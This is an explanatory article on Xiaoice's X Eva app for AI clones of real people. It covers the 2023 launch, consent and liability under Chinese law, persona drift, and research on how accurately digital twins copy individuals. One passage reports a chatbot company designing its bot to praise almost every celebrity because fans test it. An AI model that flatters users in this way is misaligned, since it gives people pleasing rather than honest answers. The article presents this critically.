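# Li Di and Xiaoice's AI clones of real people on the X Eva app

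## How Xiaoice came to clone real people

In June 2023, users of X Eva, a smartphone app from the Chinese company Xiaoice (小冰), could chat with an AI copy of Hu Wenjie, an internet personality who posts as 半藏森林. The copy answered typed messages. According to Jing Daily Culture, users who paid a small monthly fee could also receive voice messages from the copy, video call it and read its social feed. Global Times' *Online avatar actualized, providing emotional connection but with potential uncanny risks* (2023) calls the feed "Friend's Circle", which is also the Chinese name of the feed in WeChat, China's main messaging app. Jing Daily Culture reported that users had started 300,000 conversations with the copy, but didn't say who had counted them.

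"Clone" (克隆人, "cloned person") is Xiaoice's term for an AI character that imitates the looks, voice and manner of one real person, the original. The clone improvises its side of a conversation, and the original need not be present. Xiaoice uses "creator" for someone who passes an identity check and then makes and publishes a clone. The creator and the original are usually the same person.

### Li Di and the company

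Li Di ran Xiaoice when the clones appeared and often spoke publicly about them. In late 2013, while he was working on Microsoft's Bing search engine, his team began a chatbot project code-named Social Agent. Other companies were building voice assistants, and he thought they had the wrong idea, he recalled in *独家对话“小冰之父”* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Microsoft released the chatbot in China in 2014 with the character of a teenage girl. Its makers meant it more for company than for errands. A promotional profile quoted in Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) described her as "loath to follow" her users' commands.

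In July 2020 Microsoft moved Xiaoice into a separate company and kept a small share. Harry Shum, a former head of AI research at Microsoft, became chairman, and Li Di took charge of daily operations. Caixin reported that the new firm would keep 50 to 60 staff in China and 10 in Japan, about a third of the old team, and that it claimed some 660 million online users. One investor told Caixin that the company would be worth about $700 million, but hesitated to invest because of doubts about its business model. By May 2023 Li Di thought that AI avatars of individual people could become a major consumer business, according to Cheyenne Dong, a reporter for the technology site TechNode.

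Li Di no longer works at Xiaoice. By his own account, a fight over control of the company in 2024 forced him out of a project he had led for eleven years. He told 凤凰网 that he had always thought of himself as Xiaoice's founder and head, but then discovered that he could not set its direction because he was not the main shareholder. In late December 2025 he appeared at a start-up showcase with a new company, Nextie (明日新程), which had a team of seven when 凤凰网 visited in 2026. Nextie builds small language models that work on problems in groups. One of them, 小笛, is modelled on Li Di, and he said it can represent him completely when several models confer.

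### From AI beings to clones

Li Di set out the thinking behind the clones before they existed, in a speech in December 2022. *AI Digital Worker Probably to Change Life For Better* (Zou, 2022) reports that he used the term "AI being" for an AI character that deals with people as a social partner and not only as a tool. Such a character can serve customers on a company's behalf and can also make friends with users on its own. He made a commercial argument for these characters, saying that companies had spent ten years putting their business online and had reached many people but turned few of them into customers. Characters that people liked would do better, he argued. As an example he gave Xiaoice Island, an earlier app from the company, which he said kept up to 39% of its users. The report does not give the period this covers, so the figure is hard to compare with other retention rates.

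Li still held this view after the clones came out. In TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* (January 2024), he said that an AI partner with a long-term emotional bond to its user is worth more in the long run than a product that is merely useful. He conceded that chatbots themselves were no longer what interested people most.

Copying real people fits this line of thought, because a copy of an influencer starts with an audience that an invented character would have to build. Jing Daily Culture suggested that one reason Xiaoice began with influencers is that they worry less than traditional celebrities about licensing their faces and voices. An unnamed insider close to Xiaoice told Global Times that the applicants' fans could add up to more than 500 million. That total presumably counts many people several times, and it doesn't measure how many would use the app.

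Others had the same idea. In May 2023 Caryn Marjorie, an American Snapchat influencer, released CarynAI, a chatbot copy of herself built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and charged fans by the minute. Xiaoice's plan differed mainly in scale, because it wanted to run a platform where anyone might eventually have a copy.

### The launch and its numbers

On 16 May 2023 Xiaoice invited 300 people in China and Japan to join what it called the GPT Clone program. ("GPT" referred to Xiaoice's own language model.) It wanted influencers, experts and ordinary people. The company planned to go from 300 clones to 100,000 by the end of the year. Dong reported that this depended on the first 300 proving controllable. Xiaoice's stated reasons for starting small were privacy, data security and ethics.

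The first clones, all copies of social media influencers, went live on Thursday 1 June. More would follow every Thursday, but reports disagree on how many. TechNode, working from the company's announcement, wrote of a "first batch" and of "new clones" each Thursday until there were 300. Liao (2023), in *China’s AI Stocks Surge After Xiaoice Launches First Clones*, cites China National Radio for a plan to release "a new clone every Thursday". At that rate, the 300th clone would have arrived in early 2029.

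Xiaoice almost certainly meant a batch of new clones each Thursday. Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so a translator could easily turn "new clones" into "a new clone", and one clone a week could not meet the target of 100,000 by the end of December. There were 31 Thursdays from 1 June to the end of 2023, so reaching 300 clones by then would have taken about ten a week, and reaching 100,000 would have taken more than 3,000 a week. Xiaoice gave no batch size, so nobody outside the company could check its progress from week to week.

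On 4 January 2024, Xiaoice formally launched the clones as a product, alongside a line of "digital employees" for businesses, and announced that its language model had obtained registration in China. TMTPost reported that the clones had attracted 800,000 creators in six months of testing. By then users could also talk to clones on the shopping platform Taobao, although the previous June the company had confined them to its own app.

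It is doubtful that 800,000 people each published a verified clone of themselves, which would have been eight times Xiaoice's target. X Eva's app-store description, reproduced by the app directory Mergeek, states that staff manually reviewed every application for "V-certification", the badge showing that the original had launched the clone in person. Reviewing 800,000 applications in six months would mean more than 4,000 a day, including weekends. That seems like a lot for a company that started with some 70 people, even allowing for growth. More likely, the total includes everyone who had made any kind of clone in the app, or the identity check for ordinary creators was less demanding than the one for the badge. TMTPost's report does not break the figure down or give the number of clones that anybody was talking to.

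X Eva shut down soon after its maker left. In November 2025 Xiaoice announced that the app would end all services on the 30th, citing a change of business strategy, according to a Chinese newspaper report carried in the OECD's *AI Companion Apps Face Regulatory Crackdown and User Backlash* (2025).

### How a clone was made

People who wanted to be cloned applied by messaging Xiaoice on WeChat and saying they wanted to register for cloning, according to Pandaily's *Xiaoice Launches “GPT Clone Program”*. They then supplied links to their accounts on Chinese social platforms such as Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo. The company also asked for proof that the identity was the applicant's own, a rule that relates to consent.

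The next step was to record the person. Xiaoice advertised that three minutes was enough, while Pandaily and Jing Daily Culture report three to five minutes of video, plus material from the person's social media. According to the app-store text, Xiaoice also asked for "a small amount of text". The company built three things from this material.

The first was the talk. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, wrote the clone's replies. Global Times calls the model XLLM, and Liao describes it as cross-lingual, which would suit a product for both China and Japan. Three minutes of Mandarin speech comes to perhaps a page of text, far too little to teach a program a language. The model must therefore have been able to hold a conversation before it received any material from the person being cloned, and that material can only have steered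 it towards the person's habits and opinions.

Speech synthesis then read the replies aloud in the voice of the person being cloned. Such systems learn the general features of voices from many speakers, so they need only a short sample to adjust to a new one. For the video calls, Xiaoice used neural rendering, in which a neural network draws each frame of a moving face to match the speech. The finished clone appeared in X Eva, where its creator could offer it free or for a fee.

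Xiaoice planned to make 100,000 clones, so cost mattered a good deal. In *Xiaobing's "GPT human cloning Program" was launched in China and Japan*, a repost of the May announcement in rough machine English, the company says that the language side would run on the T4, a cheap and fairly old graphics processor, rather than on high-end chips such as the A100. The faces would run on ordinary CPUs, with no graphics processor. The announcement also mentions a "hybrid" of models, chosen to balance safety, emotional and factual ability, and cost, but does not explain what the hybrid consisted of.

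Xiaoice never disclosed how its language model used the personal material. There are at least two ways to do it. Engineers can train the model further on a person's words, which changes the model itself, or they can leave the model unchanged and put a written description of the person, with some sample remarks, at the start of every conversation. Xiaoice also did not say how many of an applicant's posts it used, or whether a clone kept learning from the people who talked to it. By January 2024 TMTPost was listing the creator's "memories" among the things a clone possessed, but the company did not explain where those came from. In the May announcement Li Di spoke of months of data collection, training and safety checks, but Xiaoice published no results from them.

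### What a clone is not

Several other products look much like a clone on a phone screen. The most similar is the invented companion, which Xiaoice had offered for years. Chen (2021) described a human resources manager in Beijing who began a relationship with a Xiaoice chatbot after a painful break-up. It answered her at all hours and told jokes to cheer her up. The chatbot wasn't based on a real person, so if it said something foolish or cruel, only she would be harmed. A clone that did the same could also damage the reputation of the living person it imitates.

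Livestream avatars often have a real person's face and voice. They present goods on shopping channels, typically reading from a script, so the seller knows what they will say. Xiaoice also sold livestreaming systems, as a separate product line from its clones. A clone composes each answer for the user without a script, so neither the person it copies nor the company can check its answers in advance.

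Deepfakes made without permission are harder to distinguish from Xiaoice's clones because the techniques are almost the same. In the same spring of 2023, fans trained AI models on the voice of Stefanie Sun, a popular Mandarin singer, and used them to produce covers of other people's songs. Many of these spread widely on the video site Bilibili. When Dong wrote about them, Sun had not responded publicly, and some users were already asking whether the practice was legal. Listeners can't tell from the sound of such a recording whether the singer agreed to it. A clone in Xiaoice's sense requires that agreement, so the company had to verify that the person applying for a copy was the person to be copied.

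## Consent, ownership and responsibility

Xiaoice treated the application as the consent of the person being cloned. *Xiaobing's "GPT human cloning Program" was launched in China and Japan* calls the proof of identity that Xiaoice asked for "proof of ownership", which presumably covered the linked accounts too. Pandaily's version of the announcement adds that the platform was meant to offer "authenticated" clones to an audience.

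Li Di personally said little about consent, ownership or responsibility, beyond a general assurance in the announcement that the plan was "sufficiently safe" for individuals. The only statements on who could authorise a clone and how Xiaoice would prevent misuse came from the company, which said almost nothing about ownership.

### Who may make a clone

An identity document shows who an applicant is, but somebody still has to check that the face and voice in the uploaded video belong to that person. Xiaoice capped the first batch at 300 people, citing privacy and ethics. Staff can check that many by hand, so the cap was a real safeguard while it lasted. This can't have worked the same way by January 2024, when the company counted 800,000 creators.

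Some clones on X Eva may have been copies of people who never applied. Jing Daily Culture quotes the app's description as inviting users to "create or become a clone", which suggests that making a clone and being copied were separate activities. X Eva also had a badge for clones that the original had launched in person, which would have had little use if every clone met that condition. TMTPost reported that the app checked creators' identities, but a creator with a genuine identity card could still upload a video of someone else.

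Chinese law required consent whatever the app allowed. Article 1019 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids making, using or publishing a person's likeness without their consent, apart from exceptions set by law. It also forbids infringing a person's right to their likeness by forging it with information technology. Article 1023 extends this protection to the voice. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces both articles in a case summary. By its wording, Article 1019 requires permission even for a clone that nobody else sees, because making a likeness without consent is enough to breach it.

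A more specific rule took effect on 10 January 2023, four months before Xiaoice's announcement. The *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, issued by the internet regulator and two ministries, governs "deep synthesis", its term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and virtual scenes. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) lists AI dubbing and virtual-idol apps among the services that may fall under it. Under Article 14, a company that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and to obtain that person's separate consent, which means agreement to this particular use rather than acceptance of general terms of service.

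Article 14 therefore leaves it to the user to get the person's consent. Xiaoice's rule, as announced, was stricter, because the person being cloned had to apply. But the identity check was a smaller concession than it looked, because Article 9 of the same provisions already required companies to verify their users' real identities, for which a phone number can be enough.

### The dispute over the first influencer

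The most public quarrel about the clones was over Xiaoice's choice of influencer, not consent. Xiaoice had presented the first clones as the influencers' own creations. Jing Daily Culture reported that one hashtag about the clone of Hu Wenjie drew 39 million views and more than 9,000 discussions. Critics accused the company of courting controversy and feared that disgraced celebrities could use clones to return to the public and escape the consequences of their actions. This is a practical concern in China, where platforms and trade associations can keep performers out of work after misconduct.

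Xiaoice replied that it believed in second chances for clones, provided they kept to the law. This position has some merit, since a technology company is badly placed to judge people's private conduct, and Hu was under no legal bar. But the critics had asked whether it was right to give certain people a new way to reach an audience, not whether the clone was legal, and Xiaoice answered as if anything lawful were acceptable. It is also odd to offer the second chance to the clone, which has done nothing, when the original would gain the audience and the income. A clone of a performer whom platforms had banned would be a harder case, because it would get round the ban in the performer's own name. In its reported reply, Xiaoice did not say whether it would have accepted such an application.

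### A public figure, an employee and an ex-partner

Public figures are the easiest people to copy, because three minutes of video was enough for Xiaoice and anyone can find that much of a well-known actor or streamer. Nothing technical stops a fan from making the clone, so public figures are protected only by the rule about who may apply and by the courts.

The leading Chinese ruling, described in Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, concerns an accounting app in which users could set up an "AI companion". Users chose the companion's name, picture and relationship to them, and many chose a public figure whom the court calls He. The company's software grouped these companions and recommended "He" to other users. Users could also "train" the character by uploading phrases, photographs and animated images that suited it. Some users reviewed these, and the software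 sorted the uploads into a stock of replies that made people feel they were talking to He.

He sued. The company answered that users had named and trained the companion and uploaded its material, that its terms forbade infringement, and that it had deleted the companion after He complained. The court rejected this defence of "technology neutrality". Because the company had designed the rules and algorithms that produced the companions, the court treated it as a provider of content, not merely of technology. It ordered the company to apologise and pay 203,000 yuan in compensation. The company appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

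The court also held that a virtual character built from a person's name, likeness and personality traits comes under that person's personality rights, which protect name, likeness, voice, reputation and dignity. Personality traits matter because a clone copies a person's manner as well as their appearance. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court included the case in a list of model rulings on personality rights. Xiaoice could therefore have known when it launched the clones that a fan-made copy of a celebrity would be unlawful and that blaming the fans would probably fail as a defence.

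Some AI clones imitate people who have died and cannot apply for one. In 2026 developers released an AI package that imitated Zhang Xuefeng, a college-admissions adviser who had died. According to the OECD's *Unauthorized AI Clone of Zhang Xuefeng Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2026), they built it from his copyrighted works and personal data without consent, and his company was investigating. Xiaoice's rule, read strictly, would have excluded such a clone. Article 994 of the Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over the use of the name or likeness, but only after somebody has made the copy.

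Consent is harder to judge in employment, because an employer often holds the recordings lawfully. Caixin Global's AI-written summary of its June 2026 cover story describes Li Yao, a former video editor who found an AI copy of her voice in her old company's advertisements after she resigned. She spends her evenings looking for these videos and reporting them, but new ones soon replace those that are removed.

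Owning a recording does not give a company the right to clone the voice on it. The Beijing Internet Court ruled this in April 2024, according to WIPO's summary of the case. A man named Yin had recorded audio for one company, which passed it to a second company. The second company used the recording to make software that could read any text in his voice, and a third built that software into its own product. The court found that the synthetic voice still counted as Yin's in law if the public, or people in a relevant field, could recognise him by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Yin had not agreed to AI processing, so all three companies had infringed his rights. The court ordered the first two to pay him 250,000 yuan of the 600,000 he had asked for.

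Xiaoice's rule would have stopped Li Yao's employer from applying in her place. It would not have covered an employee who applies, willingly or at a manager's request, and then leaves. The company checked identity when someone made a clone, but announced no later check on whether the person cloned still agreed. According to the Caixin Global summary, legal experts say that an employment contract does not automatically let an employer use a worker's personal traits in AI indefinitely, and that proof is the biggest obstacle. Li Yao could recognise her voice in an advertisement, but a worker whose emails and decisions were used to train an AI system may never find out, and would struggle to prove it in court.

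Cloning a former partner raises another problem because the material comes from a shared private life. Zhang's *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating* describes Ex-partner.skill, a package of instructions for an AI system. Users upload chat logs, social media posts and photographs, and the AI imitates the former partner's tone and favourite phrases. They can improve the copy by adding memories of trips, eating habits, anniversaries and old arguments.

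The person who uploads a chat log wrote half of it and received the rest legitimately. China's Personal Information Protection Law also exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family purposes, although a company that processes the upload is not exempt. Article 1019 would still apply to a copy with the ex-partner's face or voice. The law is less clear about a text-only copy. The ruling for He suggests that a recognisable personality may be protected in its own right, but He was famous and thousands of strangers could recognise him, while perhaps one person would recognise an ex-partner's way of texting. Under Xiaoice's much simpler rule, there can be no clone because the ex-partner has not applied. That rule works only on a platform that checks who has applied, and people can run a package like Ex-partner.skill elsewhere.

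Regulators have since moved closer to Xiaoice's stated rule. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures on "digital virtual humans", which Tang (2026) describes in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* as virtual figures that simulate human appearance. Chen Bing (2026) explains in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* that the draft would ban modelling a particular person from their likeness or voice without consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* notes that this would have to be separate consent. The consultation closed on 6 May, and the measures were still a draft in August, when Chen Bing was urging the government to adopt them.

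Platforms have also begun to ask for evidence. A post on 凤凰网 in August 2026 described new guidance from the company behind Douyin for registering characters in animated dramas. Anyone who bases a character on a real person must submit that person's identity number and photograph, and the person must know about it, which is a weaker requirement than consent.

### Who owns it

Xiaoice told creators that they could publish a clone, charge for it and receive most of the revenue. The launch announcements do not cover who owned the recordings or the trained clone, whether a creator could take the clone to another company, or what Xiaoice would delete if a creator withdrew.

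In practice, Xiaoice had more control over a clone than its creator did. A creator who legally owned the recordings and whatever Xiaoice had made from them would still have needed the company's software to run the clone. In January 2024 Li Di told TMTPost that the company would not release the clones or the underlying models as open source for others to run and modify. When X Eva closed in November 2025, creators therefore had no obvious way to keep their clones running.

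The law favours the original, however, and a contract can only partly change that. Under Article 992 of the Civil Code, nobody can give up, transfer or bequeath personality rights, so an original can license a face or voice but cannot sell it outright. Under Article 1019, the copyright holder of a portrait may not publish or use it without the consent of the person it shows. The Beijing Internet Court has recognised that a digital avatar can be an artistic work protected by copyright if its design shows distinctive aesthetic choices, according to the National Law Review. But even if Xiaoice had copyright in the moving face it drew for a clone, it would have needed the original's continuing permission to show that face.

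A person who has been cloned can also withdraw. Under Article 1022, either side may end a likeness licence that has no fixed term after giving reasonable notice. If the licence has a fixed term, the person portrayed needs a good reason to end it and may have to compensate the other party. If a licence's wording is disputed, Article 1021 requires courts to read it in that person's favour. The Personal Information Protection Law adds a right to withdraw consent. It also requires companies to delete personal information when someone withdraws or the service ends, so the closure of X Eva should have triggered that duty.

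How completely Xiaoice could have deleted a clone depends on how it built the clone, which it never disclosed. If it kept only a written description of each person, deleting the file would remove most of the copy. A small set of adjustments trained separately for each person would be almost as easy to delete. But if the company had trained its shared model on many creators' words, it could not simply remove one person, and might have had to retrain the model. Where deletion is technically hard, the law requires a company to stop using the information for anything except storage and security. It is unclear how that rule would apply to a model that has learned somebody's way of speaking.

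Sun Tianjiao (2026) reports in *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* that some artists now license their "digital doubles" under contracts that limit AI performances and commercial use. A good licence for a clone like Xiaoice's would also have to cover what happens to the trained copy when the agreement ends.

### Who answers for what it says

When Xiaoice announced the clones, Dong pointed out that nobody had defined who would be accountable if one said or did something improper or illegal. Suppose a clone tells a fan that a rival influencer is a thief. Xiaoice's model generated the remark, but the fan may have spent half an hour prompting the clone to make it. The creator let the clone use their name and earns money from it, but took no part in the conversation and may never learn what was said.

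Article 9 of China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, gives the provider of such a service the legal responsibilities of a producer of online content. That made Xiaoice answerable to the regulator for its clones' replies. The AI companion ruling suggests that Xiaoice could also be liable in private lawsuits. The company in that case lost even though its users had supplied the words and pictures. Xiaoice's own model composed the replies, so Xiaoice would have had a weaker claim to be a neutral go-between. It could have made creators agree to cover its losses, but the rival influencer could still have sued Xiaoice.

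Creators might also be held responsible. The 2026 draft measures divide responsibility among technical suppliers, service providers, those who use a virtual human, and the platforms that distribute it. Chen Bing summarizes the rule for providers and users as whoever actually controls the virtual human bears final responsibility. This works well for a livestream avatar, because the seller writes the script. But control of an improvising clone is divided. The company sets the model's limits, the creator decides to publish the clone and can presumably take it down, and the person chatting steers the conversation. A court would have to decide which of these counts as control. The company seems most likely to be held responsible for a single bad reply, but it would be much harder to excuse a creator who knew that a clone kept defaming people and left it online.

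Jing Daily Culture warned that the person who was cloned can also be the victim if the clone becomes involved in a scandal. Xiaoice announced no procedure for people to read, correct or disown what their clones had said.

### Clones inside one app

Global Times reported in June 2023 that some Chinese social media users feared breaches of data privacy and that others might misuse clones for online fraud or commercial marketing. Xiaoice replied that it opened no technical interfaces and let clones communicate with users only inside its own app.

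A technical interface lets outside software send text to a clone and receive its voice or video in return. A fraudster could use one to connect a clone to a phone line and call the parents of the person it copied. Without it, the fraudster would have to work through the app, where Xiaoice could watch for abuse and close the account. The restriction therefore addressed one serious route to fraud. It did much less for privacy, because Xiaoice still held the faces, voices and social media histories of everyone it had copied. It also could not stop users from recording a clone's voice and feeding the recording to another cloning program. Criminals could clone an influencer without X Eva, because the influencer's videos were already public.

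Later frauds took that route. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Scams Target Chinese Celebrities, Prompt Calls for Regulation* (2026) describes fake videos and scams that used stolen faces and voices of Chinese celebrities, including the actors Yang Zi and Wang Jinsong. X Eva had closed by then. Users in 2023 were right about what voice and face cloning would make possible, but keeping Xiaoice's clones in one app could not have prevented these frauds.

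Xiaoice had said that clones would speak to users only in its own app, but this no longer held by January 2024, when TMTPost reported that the clones were on Taobao. The company may still have kept its interface closed to the public, the other part of its assurance, by making a private connection for Alibaba, Taobao's owner. The move to a shopping platform also brought the clones closer to commercial marketing, one of the uses that people had feared.

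Liability is also less clear when a second company is involved. In Yin's case, the firm that had bought the voice software at a reasonable price, believing he had given permission, had to apologise but did not have to pay. A shopping platform that relied in good faith on Xiaoice's identity checks could make the same argument if a clone turned out to have been made without consent. If that argument succeeded, the injured person would have to recover the money from Xiaoice or from whoever had uploaded the video.

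## Can a few minutes of data copy a personality?

Xiaoice's claims for its clones grew over time. According to Dong's *Microsoft spinoff Xiaoice launches AI clone program in China and Japan* (2023), the three minutes of data Xiaoice asked for in May 2023 were supposed to be enough to copy a person's personality, voice and appearance. By January 2024, TMTPost described clones with "the creator's personality, memories, knowledge, voice, and appearance". In *交往语境中的社交机器人* (2025), Han, Zhang and Dou's study of how companies build chatbot personalities, an unnamed founder of the Xiaoice team gave almost the same list and added the creator's ways of thinking and preferences.

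The items on this list need very different data. A short video contains a person's voice and face, but only the memories they mention. If a fan asks a clone about its first day at school and the real person never spoke or posted about it, the model must either decline to answer or make something up.

Knowledge is hard to copy because the model has more of it than the person does. A clone of a make-up influencer could probably explain tax law unless someone restricted its answers. Judgment is even harder to copy, because the clone has to answer new questions as the original would.

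An influencer's posts could supply some of what the video lacks, so "three minutes" understates the data for people who had posted for years, though it may be about right for an ordinary person who rarely posts. Another remark in the study, also from an unnamed Xiaoice founder, was that recreating someone's character and values with AI had once taken two or three months and by 2024 might take one to seven days. That remark is about speed, not the quality of the likeness.

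### How a model plays a part and loses it

A language model can play many characters because it continues whatever text it receives. If the text opens with a description of a sarcastic comedian from Shanghai, sarcastic replies become more likely. For each new reply, the model processes the description and the conversation so far. At first the description makes up most of that text. An hour later it is a small part of a long transcript, and if one reply was blandly polite, the model now has that reply to imitate too. Developers also train most chat models to behave as a helpful assistant, and these models tend to fall back on that character when the description loses influence.

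Li Di described the problem in much the same way in September 2026, when he told 凤凰网 that writing a prompt for a model is like hypnotising it, with very unstable results. He compared the model to an inexperienced actor who is told before going on stage that he is a guerrilla captain. The actor remembers for two minutes and then forgets, because new context keeps coming in. Others must keep reminding him of the part, and he must keep reminding himself. Li was talking about his new company's AI agents, not X Eva, but the same would be true of any clone that ran on a written description.

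Experiments support him. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Newer models also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations on transcripts of long programming sessions and found that drift was not confined to one developer's models, though the amount varied a good deal.

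The subject of a conversation also affects how well a model stays in character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when they helped with code or writing. They moved furthest from it in philosophical conversations about AI and when users were working through emotional problems. The models weren't playing another character, so the result doesn't show where a clone would drift. But it is a bad sign for a product that lonely fans might use to talk about their feelings.

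A reminder brought every model in *ContextEcho* closer to its intended manner. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a system for making digital copies of people, keeps a regularly updated file on each person's identity, speaking style, values and recent commitments. It gives the model this file and the latest part of the conversation instead of the whole history. This is Li Di's remedy for the forgetful actor. But it can only keep a clone faithful to the file, so if the file describes the person badly, the clone will be consistently wrong.

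### Xiao Di

Li Di makes a stronger claim for Xiao Di (小笛), a model of himself. He says it can "fully represent" him (完全代表我) among other AI agents. It has 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is small enough to run on a personal device.

The interviewer from 凤凰网 asked Li how he had turned his own thinking and experience into a model. Li cited few-shot learning, or learning from a small number of examples, and said his team had worked on training with less data since 2017. He also mentioned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. He objected to putting written examples in prompts, saying that models copy them too closely, and said he wanted "soft prompts" without examples. In machine learning, a soft prompt is usually a set of numbers, learned in training, that steers a model in place of written instructions.

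Li described the method but gave no test results or example of a question that he and Xiao Di had answered separately. 量子位's *仅4B大小可端侧部署！卡帕西预言的"认知模型"被国产做出来了* (2026) reports that his company's 4-billion-parameter model performs on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but a model can be very capable without resembling Li Di. A faithful copy would also share his blind spots, and Li himself argues that agents work better together when their blind spots differ.

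A fair test wouldn't be hard to set up. Li could record his decisions on, say, 40 business proposals that Xiao Di has never seen, and decide on them again a few weeks later to show how consistent he is. Xiao Di would judge the same proposals, as would a general model that had only read Li's published interviews. If the general model did equally well, the special training would have added nothing. Counting matching answers wouldn't be enough, because if most executives would reject 35 of the proposals, a model that rejected all of them would score 35. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore measures how well a copy reproduces one person's pattern of answers separately from how many it gets right. Some of the proposals should also come up in long arguments with other agents, where Li says Xiao Di can stand in for him and where models tend to drift.

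His colleagues could also read unlabelled answers and try to pick out his. In 2025, the blogger ncase similarly tried to make an AI clone that ncase's own friends couldn't tell from the original. Li has no standard test to use. *InterviewSim* (2026) notes that the field still lacks both datasets and agreed methods for judging simulations of real individuals at scale.

### Tests on more than a thousand people

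In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to copy 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their lives and opinions, which produced an average of 6,491 words per person. The researchers gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to imitate that person. The model and the person then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

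People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They repeated 81.25% of their own answers, and the models matched 68.85%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the study's headline figure of 85%. By the same measure, models given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%. Models given a short paragraph the person had written about themselves, probably the nearest thing in the study to the "small amount of text" that Xiaoice asked for, did no better, at 70%.

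In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and measured agreement with each person's own survey answers.

| What the model received | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| A fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

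The best evidence in Xiaoice's favour is that a fifth of the interview, about 24 minutes of talk, gave about three-quarters of the benefit of the full two hours. But that is still eight times as long as Xiaoice's recording, and the researchers cut the transcripts at random, so what remained could still cover childhood, work and politics. Three minutes in front of a camera may cover only one subject. Given the full interview, the newer model did hardly better than the old one. The two versions are not strictly comparable, since the participants' own consistency also differed, but the information about the person seems to have been the main limit.

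The copies did badly at predicting what people would do with money. Participants played five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based copies were off by 0.28 on average. Guessing the group's average choice for every participant gave the same error. When participants played again, their own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The interviews therefore did not help the model predict people's choices, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a clone with their judgment.

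Another group got much weaker results. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, which took each person 2.42 hours on average. They gave the answers to a language model to make a "digital twin" of each person. In an early test, the twins were 72% accurate on questions they had not seen, compared with about 82% for people answering the same questions a second time.

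Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their accuracy score measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale where the person answered 5 gets 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the correlation between their answers and the humans' was only about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's and were closer to the generic model's than to those of the humans they copied. Li Di similarly complains that large models' answers are too balanced and too alike.

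The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. A copy can match most of a person's answers by giving the most common ones. Peng and colleagues tested whether the twins could predict who would score higher or lower than others on the same question, which is harder. They also used many new situations, while the General Social Survey covers familiar topics.

In their revision, Park and colleagues checked whether their own copies were generic too. Models given only demographic information were generic, agreeing with a generic model 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Models given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73%. So a strong model with hours of material can capture some of what is particular to a person's attitudes. There is little reason to think Xiaoice could do this in 2023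 with a few minutes of video of an ordinary user. An influencer with thousands of posts is a more promising subject, and the model's training data may already include text about a famous one. Neither group tested influencers or ran tests in Chinese.

### Sounding like someone

An influencer's fans notice a clone's catchphrases, timing, jokes and reactions to compliments, but surveys miss nearly all of this. When Park and colleagues had a model reduce the interviews to bullet points, which removed each person's way of speaking but kept the facts, agreement fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. A copy can therefore score well on a survey and sound nothing like the person. A clone with the right voice and a few favourite phrases might also delight fans while getting the influencer's opinions wrong.

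A persona's manner can also fade while its survey answers stay the same. In *Stable Personas* (2026), researchers had models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The models' in-character answers to a questionnaire barely changed between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation. But observers who rated the conversations saw the symptoms weaken in characters that started with strong or moderate ones.

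*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a conceptual paper, suggests judging a clone by whether it changes as the original would have changed, with the "same climate, different weather", rather than by sameness. A clone that only repeats an influencer's old phrases would fail that standard.

Xiaoice's experience was in building a character that was not based on a real person. Han, Zhang and Dou interviewed 30 specialists between 2018 and 2024, including six from the company. A technical lead on the Xiaoice team described five parts of the chatbot's personality. The team chose the first, its persona, which was a playful, mischievous girl from Beijing. The other four were its understanding of the world and its social relations, its abilities (such as telling jokes or talking back), its opinions and its style of speech. The researchers class these four as traits that develop through contact with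 users, though the technical lead said the team designed much of them too.

The team could make Xiaoice funnier without getting her wrong, because she isn't a copy of a real person. A founder at another chatbot company told the researchers that a bot's values should follow its user's, and that his company's bot praised almost every celebrity because fans would test it. A companion that agrees with everyone may be good company, but it would be a poor copy of an opinionated person. The researchers acknowledge that most of their interviewees made such products and may have avoided discussing the ethical drawbacks.

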